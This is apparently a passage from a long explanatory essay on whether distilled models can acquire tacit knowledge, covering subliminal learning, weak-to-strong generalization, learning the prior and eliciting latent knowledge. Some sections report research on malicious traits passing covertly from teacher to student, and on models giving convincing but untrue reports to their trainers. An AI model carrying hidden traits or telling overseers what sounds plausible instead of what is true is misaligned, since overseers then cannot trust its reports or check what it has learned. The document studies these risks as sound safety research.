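The same reply pointed out that reinforcement learning already does much of what iterated amplification was meant to do. A model takes a long time to work something out and then learns to do it faster, as in the example where the number of attempts falls from eight to 1.3. Another participant thought that models miss something people gain from long reflection. Someone who thinks about a question for a week develops intuitions about it and similar questions, whereas a model's weights stay the same while it writes. Distillation could provide this benefit by changing the weights between rounds,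 but only if the results are good enough to learn from.

In a further reply, a participant argued that a model also needs a sense of which paths are worth trying. The many mathematics and programming examples on the internet can give it roughly human intuitions, and reinforcement learning can sharpen them, but the participant expected this to reach a limit. Such a limit could arise with GRPO. If a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail more than 99.9% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

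## Students that learn what their training examples do not state

Self-distillation trains a model on examples of the task it should get better at. In two other kinds of experiment, the student ends up with something its examples do not show. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers written by the teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, a model trains on a weaker model's labels but gives better answers than those labels. The first effect copies something from the teacher's weights, while the second draws on what the student learned in pretraining.

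### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the procedure for language models:

1. A model receives an instruction such as "You love cats." This makes it the teacher.
2. The teacher answers requests that have nothing to do with the trait, usually to continue a list of numbers.
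3. A filter removes any reply that refers to the trait.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. This is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran this procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They asked 50 questions 100 times each and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. These are the results for a teacher that loved wolves:

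| Student | Standing instruction during the test | Answers that name the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Qwen's default | 8.9% |
| Trained at rank 8 | Same as in training | 20.8% |
| Trained at rank 32 | Same as in training | 50.4% |
| Trained at rank 32 | None | 12.9% |
| Trained at rank 512 | Same as in training | 10.3% |

The rank belongs to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap training method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns only a correction to them:

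W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their shared width, or rank, and α is a constant. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The preference for wolves was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. Without that prompt, the student named wolves only slightly more often than the untrained model did with it, so the student had learned to favour wolves in a particular context rather than in general.

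### Why teacher and student need the same start

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why, for the case where each takes one small training step. The argument here follows *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L be the loss on the teacher's task, which is low when a network does the task well. The teacher takes one step:

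Δ_T = −η_T ∇L(θ₀)

The student then has to match some output of the teacher on some input. The output can have nothing to do with the task, and the input can be random noise. Let J hold the rate at which this output changes with each weight. After a small step, the teacher's output differs from the student's by J Δ_T. The student takes a step that reduces the squared difference:

Δ_S = η_S Jᵀ J Δ_T

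The change in the student's loss on the teacher's task is then approximately

∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η_S/η_T) ‖J Δ_T‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step can't make the student worse at the teacher's task. The step makes the student better unless J Δ_T is zero, in which case the teacher's training did not change the output the student has to match.

For example, suppose the teacher's training raised two weights by 0.2 and 0.1, and the unrelated output equals the first weight minus the second. The teacher's output has then risen by 0.1. With η_S at 0.5, the student raises the first weight by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's changes is still positive, at 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, because the teacher's first weight changed more than its second.

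In ordinary training, a step on one question can improve or worsen the answer to another, because the dot product of their gradients can have either sign. Here the student and teacher start from the same weights, which fixes the sign. If the student started from different weights, its J and ∇L would differ from the teacher's, and the square would not appear. The theorem also assumes that both steps are small enough for outputs to change in proportion to the change in weights, and it does not guarantee any minimum gain for the student.

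### Reading digits without seeing one

Real training takes thousands of steps, which the theorem does not cover. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher trained on labelled digits, and the student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

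Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each training step with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two directions were slightly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When they removed this tiny shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

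This is the clearest case so far of weights acquiring a skill that the training examples don't describe. A person can't write down a complete rule for reading handwriting, and the student received no such rule and no digits.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect weakens easily. In most of the networks tested, students trained on six extra outputs came close to their teachers' accuracy, but the transfer declined once the teacher had moved far from their shared starting weights. In a more ordinary setting, a network learned to recognise both digits and clothes, and the teacher was then trained further to confuse trousers with sandals. The student was trained only to match the teacher's answers about digits, on real pictures of digits. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion. A small network of a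 simpler type passed on about 41% of it, and wider versions passed on less. (Quantum circuits, the main subject of the paper, passed on 95%.) Answers to ordinary questions may therefore reveal much less about a teacher's weights than outputs that researchers add for the purpose.

### A small difference in many numbers

Language models also transmit the trait through many weak signals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how strongly a reply r bears the mark of the teacher's instruction:

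G(r) = log P(r | biased instruction) − log P(r | neutral instruction)

The average of G over the teacher's own replies can't be negative. Suppose a teacher that loves owls writes the number 87 in 12% of places where an unbiased model would write it in 10%, and is otherwise the same. The average of G per number is 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90), or about 0.002. A reader could conclude nothing from one list, but over 100,000 numbers the total is about 210, so the teacher is about e²¹⁰ times as likely as the unbiased model to produce the data.

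Training adds these signals up. When Liu and colleagues applied single examples to an untrained student, the correlation between an example's G and its effect on the student was 0.05 to 0.27. They also sorted the examples into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average G and the student's total movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that increase comes from averaging, which removes noise from any correlation. But the increase also fits the theorem and the experiment with digits, where a slight tendency in each step produced a large change.

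Blank and colleagues looked for this change in the network's activations, the values it computes as it processes a text. They found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. When they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the direction to a model without the instruction, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. Training also shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of its new preference. For four of the sixteen animals they tried (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the direction didn't change the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

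The link between an animal and certain numbers seems to be largely an accident of the particular weights that teacher and student share, so a student without those weights can't trace the numbers back to the animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link is instead a real association, such as cats with the number nine because of their nine lives. They added random noise to the shared weights, which should obscure real associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

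Researchers still disagree about much of this. Hadley and Gultepe found a constant direction only in students whose teachers had a direction added to their activations, not in students whose teachers had received an instruction. They also report that almost every Llama student adopted its teacher's favorite animal, while Nief and colleagues found no transfer in the same model. Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that the preference does not appear when all the weights are trained, but all the weights were trained in the experiment with digits. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how it trains them for customers.

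### A reader with the right weights

People can't find the trait in the numbers, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the original model can help recover it. The paper's method, SALVE, first trains a string of 128 artificial tokens that, when used as the instruction, makes the original model predict the numbers as well as possible. The same model then puts this instruction into words. Finally, SALVE compares many wordings, one sentence at a time, and keeps those that lead the model to predict the numbers best. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed instructions and revised them based on their scores, it named the animal in none of 20 runs.

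The method works because, on average, no instruction predicts a teacher's replies better than the one that produced them. SALVE found the trait even in data from which students had learned nothing. Hu and colleagues then got some of those students to learn it by changing the training, for instance by adding a few meaningless tokens to the students' instruction.

This limits what we can learn about tacit knowledge from the experiments on favourite animals. The teacher's trait was not visible in the numbers, but it began as a few short sentences that anyone could have sent to the student as a message. The experiment with digits is the only one in which the teacher passed on a skill that people can't put into words.

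### What hidden transfer could do for iterated amplification

Suppose an earlier version of X has a preference, and the worker keeps it out of every final answer. A perfect copy of the amplified system would then show no sign of the preference on any question. If the next X acquires the preference anyway, through subliminal learning, it is not a perfect copy of the system it trained on, and the relocation claim's assumption of perfect imitation is false.

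However, the preference was already in the earlier X. Hidden transfer can carry a trait from one round to the next, but it can't supply a skill that no model in the loop has. The 2018 method hardly needs hidden transfer to preserve traits, because each round continues training X from its existing weights.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a human expert. The code reviewer's brain did not start from the same weights as X, so the theorem gives no reason to expect X to learn more of her skill than her verdicts show. If she labels programs only as hard or easy to maintain, X doesn't also pick up her talent for writing clear error messages. X's initial training can still matter a great deal, because her verdicts can draw out knowledge that X gained from it.

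### Better answers than the supervisor gave

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied that kind of knowledge. They trained a strong pretrained model on the predictions of a weaker one and tested whether it could outperform the weaker one. The setup represents a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

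PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the novice from the earlier example judges 700 of 1,000 programs correctly, X trained on his verdicts judges 840 correctly, and X trained on repair records judges 900 correctly. The PGR is 140/200, or 70%. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero. When the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, small differences in the student's accuracy change the PGR greatly. If the supervisor judges 880 programs correctly and the ceiling is 900, ten more correct judgments by the student raise the PGR by 50 percentage points.

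*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the best-known result, in which a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised only by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The strong model was trained to reproduce the weak model's labels, including the mistakes, but did not simply imitate them.

### Twenty steps with a bad teacher

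A small calculation shows how pretraining can make this happen. Take the earlier novice who judges programs by length alone, and for simplicity let X's pretrained sense of which ones are hard to maintain always be right. Write m = 1 when X senses that a program is hard and m = −1 when it senses that it is easy. Write l = 1 for a long program and l = −1 for a short one. X has had so much practice with code quality that m reaches the last layer as a signal three times as large as l:

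score = w₁ · 3m + w₂ · l

A positive score means "hard to maintain". Both weights start at zero, and each step averages the update from the reviewer's example over all 1,000 programs, with η = 0.1 as before.

The labels match l on all 1,000 programs and m on only 700. But because the signal for m is larger, the first step gives a score of 0.18m + 0.05l. For a long, harmless table of constants, m is −1 and l is 1. Its score is −0.13, so X classifies it as easy to maintain, although the novice's label says the opposite. After this step, X classifies every program correctly, including the 300 that its teacher got wrong, so its PGR is 100%.

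With further training, X can match more labels only by relying more on length. After about twenty steps, the score is roughly 0.67m + 0.70l, and X agrees with the novice about every program. It now classifies 700 of them correctly, as the novice does, so its PGR is zero.

If the two signals were equally large, the first step would give 0.02m + 0.05l, and X would copy the novice from the start. The improvement therefore depends on pretraining, which made the right pattern easier to learn than the wrong one. This violates the premises that X contributes nothing of its own and that it imitates perfectly.

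Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that something similar can happen in a small convolutional network with plentiful data. The strong network corrects the weak one's labels early in training, but too much training can later undo some of the gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists early stopping as one of three common explanations. The other two are that the student can represent more patterns than the teacher and that its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly.

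*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that connects the gain to the student's disagreement with its teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how much the student's answers differ from the labels, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.20 and ε is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. Disagreeing with the labels helps only when ε is small. Proofs of such results often assume that the student can represent the correct answers, which is a strong assumption when nobody fully understands the judgment being learned.

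### Two novices with the same accuracy

Whether a student can improve on bad labels depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Let e(x) be the probability that the label for program x is wrong. With enough labels and no prior knowledge, the student X learns to give the correct verdict a probability of about 1 − e(x). Its more probable verdict is therefore right wherever e(x) is below one half.

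For the careless novice from the earlier example, e(x) is 0.3 everywhere, so X can learn to judge every program correctly. For the novice who goes by length, e(x) is 1 for 300 programs, and X learns to misjudge those programs. Both novices are 70% accurate, so you can't tell from accuracy alone how much a student could improve on them.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the point about systematic errors more formally. If the weak labels are biased, the usual training does not produce a consistent estimator, one that approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows.

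Recent theory gives conditions for success in simple cases. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed two-layer networks in which the teacher is narrower than the student. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. It also warns against training the strong model too long.

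*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels. Labels that are confident and wrong do the most damage, especially when the new questions differ from those the supervisor learned on. The paper proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, and claims that this closes nearly all of the gap. This approach treats training as data selection, so it needs a way to recognise bad labels. A supervisor who judges programs by length would be equally sure about every long program, so his confidence would not show which labels were wrong.

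### Where pretraining gets its skill

When weak-to-strong generalization succeeds, the labels mainly select among abilities that X already acquired from text written by many people. A corpus of code may contain programs along with later fixes, complaints about them, and the versions that replaced them. A model that learns to predict such text can pick up patterns that no single author noticed or described. X may therefore have some of the reviewer's tacit skill before she gives her first verdict, even though no worker has put that skill into a message.

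For skills like this, the difficulty becomes getting pretraining data that reflects the relevant knowledge. If a company's own software fails for reasons that no public text reflects, X won't have learned those reasons in pretraining, so no one's labels can draw them out.

### Checking what the student has learned

Both effects leave the supervisor uncertain about what X has learned. Hidden transfer works for harmful traits as well as harmless ones. Liu and colleagues instructed a teacher to behave maliciously and had it write lists of numbers. After a student trained on these lists, 29.55% of its valid answers to ordinary questions were malicious. Penalising any large movement towards the trait during training reduced the share to 6.45%, with little loss in accuracy on the number task. But developers have to name the trait in advance to use this penalty. SALVE doesn't need this, though it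 was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher through its activations instead of an instruction.

Another possible safeguard is to train a student that starts from a different model than the teacher. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, although Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Redwood Research considers a similar risk when developers distil a model they distrust into one they trust. The examples may contain so much information about the first model that the second develops a similar internal structure, and with it the same dangerous tendencies. This could happen even if no example contains a bad action, so a worker who reads every answer before X trains on it would not notice.

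With weak-to-strong generalization, the worker can see that X disagrees with her but may not know who is right. The novice in the calculation needs correct labels to compute a PGR, or even to decide when to stop training. Without them, he can only check how often X agrees with him. Between the first step and the twentieth, X's agreement with him rises from 70% to 100%, while its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

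## The proposal to learn a prior from data too large for any worker to read

Sometimes an expert's best reason for trusting an intuition is that similar intuitions have usually been right. Paul Christiano discussed such cases in 2020, including the sense that some code will be hard to maintain. A programmer asked to justify this may only be able to say that it belongs to a large group of intuitions she has built up over many years, and that these have predicted well. Christiano observed that choosing hypotheses by their track record alone starts to look like machine learning. It can also produce hypotheses that nobody understands.

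He called a fact accessible if the people training a model can check it, or if a model that learns to report checkable facts will also report this one correctly. Other facts are inaccessible. Whether a machine will break tomorrow is accessible, because the trainers can wait a day and see. Damage to one of its parts may be inaccessible if it is hard to observe. A model might track such damage internally, because this helps it predict breakdowns, without ever describing it.

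Trainers could reward the model for describing the damage plausibly and consistently. But a capable model can also earn that reward by predicting which description the trainers will find most convincing, and Christiano feared that training might produce this policy more easily than honest reporting. Unlike Polanyi's cyclist, who cannot state what she knows, a model might be able to state what it has learned, but its trainers can't tell whether the statement is true or merely convincing.

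Christiano therefore doubted that amplification could solve the alignment problem on its own, and he had the same doubt about debate, a method in which two models argue before a human judge. He expected that some important knowledge would eventually be of a kind that amplification never produces, so the distilled model would never receive it. He did not consider this a special weakness of amplification, because he knew of no method that made progress on the problem. He still thought iterated amplification was the best concrete strategy to develop.

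He thought the missing knowledge would matter in practice. A company that made every decision by testing what it could easily measure would use up what it could not measure, such as the maintainability of its code and the goodwill of its customers. People who relied only on accessible facts might similarly lose out to AI systems that used the rest.

### A network that predicts the planets

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Its astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts positions accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, since that is surely the most compact way to make such predictions, but nobody can read the laws off its weights. If the astronomers also reward it for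 short, plausible explanations, they will get explanations that seem plausible to people who don't know the laws.

One commenter rejected the presumption because ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without Newton's laws. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a network has found those laws. It may have found something closer to the ancient system of circles moving on circles, which contains no force or mass.

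Distillation does not by itself solve the astronomers' problem. A network can absorb far more observations than any worker can read, but X trains on the amplified worker's answers. Suppose the observations fill a million pages and each worker reads three. If the workers' messages do not lead them to the law, X learns to reproduce their poor guesses.

The designers could train X on the observations instead, since outside data can supply knowledge that no worker had. But observations only provide labels for questions about positions. No record shows what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the sun lost half its mass, so a worker has to write the label for that question. She can ask X where Mars will be next year, but the answer doesn't tell her why Mars moves as it does.

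The workers could also carry out gradient descent themselves, since a tree of workers can run any algorithm. They would end up with the same unreadable network after vastly more work.

### A text that people take as given

About a month after describing the problem, Christiano proposed an approach to it that he called learning the prior. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. A neural network has an implicit prior, because many sets of weights can fit the same data, and its design and training method make some of them more likely than others. Christiano thought this prior was unlike what a person would believe, and wanted to replace it with a human one.

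Let D be a set of past cases, each with a question x and a known outcome y, and let D\* be a set of new questions. If both sets are small, a person can study D and answer the questions in D\*. If only D\* is large, people can answer a random sample of it and a network can learn to answer the rest. This is ordinary distillation, and people decide what the past implies about the new cases. If D is also too large to read, Christiano's proposal gives them a text Z to take its place:

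1. A person estimates Prior(Z), the probability that Z is true, before she considers the data.
2. People answer questions from D and D\* on the assumption that Z is true, one question at a time. A model f(y | x, Z) learns to predict what probability they would give to each outcome.
3. A search looks for the text Z\* with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the cases in D. Meanwhile f keeps training on the texts that the search is considering.
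4. The model f, or a further model trained on people's answers to a random sample of D\*, uses Z\* to answer the new questions.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives the objective from Bayes' rule:

P(Z | D) = P(Z) P(D | Z) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every text, so it does not affect which one is best. If the cases are independent, P(D | Z) is a product with one factor for each case, and its logarithm is a sum. If f predicts people perfectly, Z\* is therefore the text that a person would find most probable if she could read all of D and reason about it correctly. Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by stating that some quantity lies between 2 and 3.

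Suppose D contains the repair records of ten programs, and y indicates whether a program needed more than 100 hours of repairs. According to text A, long programs have an 80% chance of needing that much repair, and short programs have a 20% chance. According to text B, the chance is 80% for programs in which at least three modules change the same variable, and 20% for all others. Before seeing any records, a person assigns a probability of 10% to A and 1% to B. The outcome that is more likely under A occurs for six of the programs, and the outcome that is more likely under B occurs for eight.

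| Text | log Prior(Z) | Sum over ten programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, length | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | 6 ln 0.8 + 4 ln 0.2 = −7.78 | −10.08 |
| B, shared variables | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00 | −9.61 |

B is now about 1.6 times as probable as A. With 100 programs in the same proportions, B would be about 110 billion times as probable. Nobody has to look at more than one program at a time, because f applies the text to each record and a computer adds up the results.

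The prior rules out texts that only repeat the data. A list of the ten outcomes would predict them perfectly, so its log probabilities would sum to 0. But if the person splits a probability of 1% equally among the 1,024 possible lists, each has a log prior of −11.54, which is worse than the total for A or B.

This also improves on asking Flint's network for a plausible explanation. An explanation that only sounds good has no effect on the network's predictions, while Z scores well only if people who rely on it predict the data well. Christiano stressed that f is never trained to match the real outcomes. It learns only what people would predict from a given text, so whatever the system learns from D has to go into Z.

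At this stage, everything the system has learned from D is in a message. The search can find a pattern that none of the workers had noticed, and a worker who knows nothing about software maintenance can use it as soon as she reads the text. The original objection therefore fails for knowledge that nobody has stated but that a few pages could express. The system also uses people's tacit skill, because f learns how they apply a text to a case, including judgments they couldn't explain.

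Christiano acknowledged that the forecasts would not even be as good as those of a person who had practised on D for years. The code reviewer's skill comes from that kind of practice, and a few pages of notes may not replace it. He also expected the search for Z\* to be harder than fitting a network directly to D, perhaps too hard to be practical.

### Whether the network's own prior returns

Another commenter asked whether the proposal only moved the problem, since the model that predicts people's answers also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that this matters much less when the training questions are a random sample of those the model will later face. Designers can collect as many such samples as they need, because people using Z\* can answer new questions.

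A further objection was that a model could still behave badly so rarely that training would miss it. A model that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of giving none in 1,000 training answers, and a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10,000 questions. Christiano agreed that sampling only guarantees good answers on average and that rare failures need other safeguards. He thought the proposal helped by showing what a good answer is, which any safeguard needs in order to separate good behaviour from bad. He also accepted that an image classifier trained in this way would still make mistakes on images altered to fool it.

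### A library that nobody reads whole

To do better than a reader with a few pages of notes, Christiano suggested making Z much larger, for example a whole library of facts and rules of thumb. No one could read it all, so two models would debate what to predict about x if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to support their arguments. The judge of the debate might never understand most of the library. An amplified worker could use the library in a similar way.

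The knowledge is still in messages in the sense that someone could read any page of Z. Amplification had no such text before. When a question depends on a pattern in D, a debate can now quote Z. Without Z, according to a reply under a later post on the method, the debate might have to include a branch as large as the entire data set.

But someone also has to judge Prior(Z) for the whole library, which is harder than applying a few passages to one case. If a library contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. Real statements depend on one another, so a judge has to know how they fit together.

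*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why she can't work this out by comparing a few statements at a time. One tiny library contains the statements that the number rolled is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Another contains the first two statements and, as its third, that the number is 2 or 3. In both libraries, each statement has a 1/2 chance of being true, and any two have a 1/4 chance of both being true. But all three statements in the first library are true if the number is 1, which has a 1/4 chance, while those in the second can never all be true. Workers who compare only two statements at a time can't tell the libraries apart, and similar examples exist for any larger limit on how many statements they compare at a time.

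The problem of limited workspaces also arises in judging what is plausible. An experienced scientist may sense that a body of claims is inconsistent but be unable to say which claims conflict. Geoffrey Irving, who studied this part of the proposal with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, hoped that under suitable assumptions people could recover the overall probability from small groups of statements. No one had shown which assumptions would be safe.

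The library might also have to be far larger than the network. Christiano therefore suggested having a model M produce any part of it on request, instead of writing it out. A person could start with a complicated idea and have M explain it in terms of simpler ones until they understood it.

Searching for the best version of M is difficult, so he added a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, to select which library M describes. Iterated amplification would train M to propose hypotheses as an amplified person would. The search would then adjust z to maximise

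log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z)

The system now stores what it learns from D in z, which nobody can read. A person can read what M writes from z, but only in small pieces and only if she asks for the right ones. She also has to trust that f bases its predictions on the same content that M shows her. The proposal thus returns to storing knowledge in numbers that training adjusts, but it still requires that messages be able to express all of that knowledge. A skill like the reviewer's fits this design only if M can break it into steps that people can follow.

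### Huskies on grass

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained a simpler version of the proposal with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs D is on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. D is perfectly fitted both by the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog and by the rule that any photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A network might well learn the white-pixel rule, but people would find it absurd, so the human prior favours the description of the dog. Labellers can then use this description to recognise a husky on grass, and a network learns from their labels.

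Barnes expected that in practice people would compare pairs of texts or answers instead of stating exact probabilities, and that models would learn the probabilities from these comparisons.

She recognised that words might be a poor medium even for this task. Explaining how to recognise each breed is probably much harder than showing examples, and a labeller who checks for listed features may do worse than one who relies on unconscious pattern recognition. Diagrams could help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help people understand instructions about how proteins fold.

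Barnes's alternative was to make Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, which might include, for example, that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. People could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works. She compared this to helping a blind person label the photographs. Instructions in words would have to start from individual pixels, but someone who knows that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active can reach a sensible conclusion.

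The notes are messages, but the skill of recognising an ear stays in the network's weights. A worker can call this skill, as the novice could call the reviewer's through X. But she can also combine the detectors in new ways and check how they connect. For instance, if someone has labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, she may notice that ears and fur have no effect on it and give the annotated network a low prior probability. This works only if she can understand the network well enough to judge the notes, which Barnes considered an open problem.

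Christiano moved in a similar direction. In a discussion about a year after his original proposal, someone asked whether the proposal assumed that the important information in D could be condensed into a much smaller object, the way the laws of physics summarise the movements of planets. Christiano replied that a trained network's weights already summarise D, so Z only needs to compete with them and should be about the same size. His main worry was that Z might have to look very much like the weights. He had become less optimistic about using a huge library described by a separate model, and now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the original network.

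According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving also considered this a likely endpoint in 2022. The proposal would then come close to interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed the method as a possible addition to debate. She thought it pointed in the right direction but doubted that its supporters had anything in mind "that actually seems like it would work" (quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*).

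### Gradient descent and science

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, is meant to report whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor may have inferred what happened, but a reporter that has learned to imitate human judgments will report that the diamond is still there.

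The researchers try to solve such cases by playing two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a plausible situation in which it fails. One proposal is to use amplification or debate to train AI assistants that help people do science, so that people understand everything the predictor has learned. The breaker may assume that gradient descent finds some knowledge with much less computation than science does. People and their assistants would then need far more computation than was used to train the predictor, or they would not understand some of what it had learned.

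Protein folding illustrates the possible gap. Training a network to predict a protein's shape may take much less compute than training one that can explain step by step why the protein folds that way. A future biologist might get the best predictions from large networks and know only that those networks predict well. If the vault's AI then exploited some physical effect that people did not understand, the reporter would miss it.

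The researchers call this plausible but do not claim to prove it. They acknowledge that a builder might win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Their counterexample also makes an assumption very favorable to amplification, that the AI assistants honestly report whatever they find.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that this is only an argument about the cost of computation. Someone who owns a valuable diamond can pay more for a vault that works. She could also use debate to choose the vault's actions directly, leaving no cheaper, less understandable system to keep up with. The objection is correct about the diamond, and it shows that the counterexample does not prove workers can never reach the knowledge by exchanging messages. But a company that pays many times as much as its competitors for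 the same ability may not survive, so cost alone can rule out a method in practice.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* next proposes learning the prior, which aims to give people the results of gradient descent instead of waiting for science to catch up. The method searches for the change to human beliefs that would best predict the data. In reply, the breaker supposes that the best set of beliefs has no place for familiar ideas such as "diamond" or "robber". People could use these beliefs to predict what the camera will show and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the vault. The researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

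The same could happen to Flint's astronomers. A text describing circles moving on circles might let people predict every position correctly, but they could not learn from it what the planets weigh. Its success on D would not show that anything was missing.

People can come to understand a model that is unfamiliar at first. If we received the program for a complete simulation of our world, we could run it and watch which parts changed when a person in it moved or spoke. The researchers think it might become obvious within a few years how the program corresponds to the world, even if writing it would have taken us thousands. They worry more about models with no clear structure, which mix useful correlations and habits of reasoning in ways that people have no words for. These models resemble the most difficult cases of tacit knowledge, because it isn't clear that what they contain can be fully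 stated in human terms.

Some later work looks for the knowledge inside the network rather than relying on its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) takes a model that has the relevant knowledge but may not answer truthfully, and searches its activations for patterns that reliably indicate the truth.

### Testing the planets example

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to Flint's thought experiment. They simulated planets orbiting many different suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

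The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned Newtonian mechanics, these should have been enough for it to work out the force elsewhere, but its answers were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these answers, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the set of solar systems they examined. The commenter was therefore right to doubt Flint's presumption in the case of this network.

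Vafa and colleagues describe their method as a test of a model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. This is close to what Christiano meant by a network's implicit prior. They also applied it to the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They assigned each position a random label, trained the model on a few examples and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that ended in the same position. Models tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is useful for predicting the next move but is not the same as knowing the board.

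In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the planet network had failed. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and it started with no information that token 3,500 was next to token 3,501. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law in which force depends on distance.

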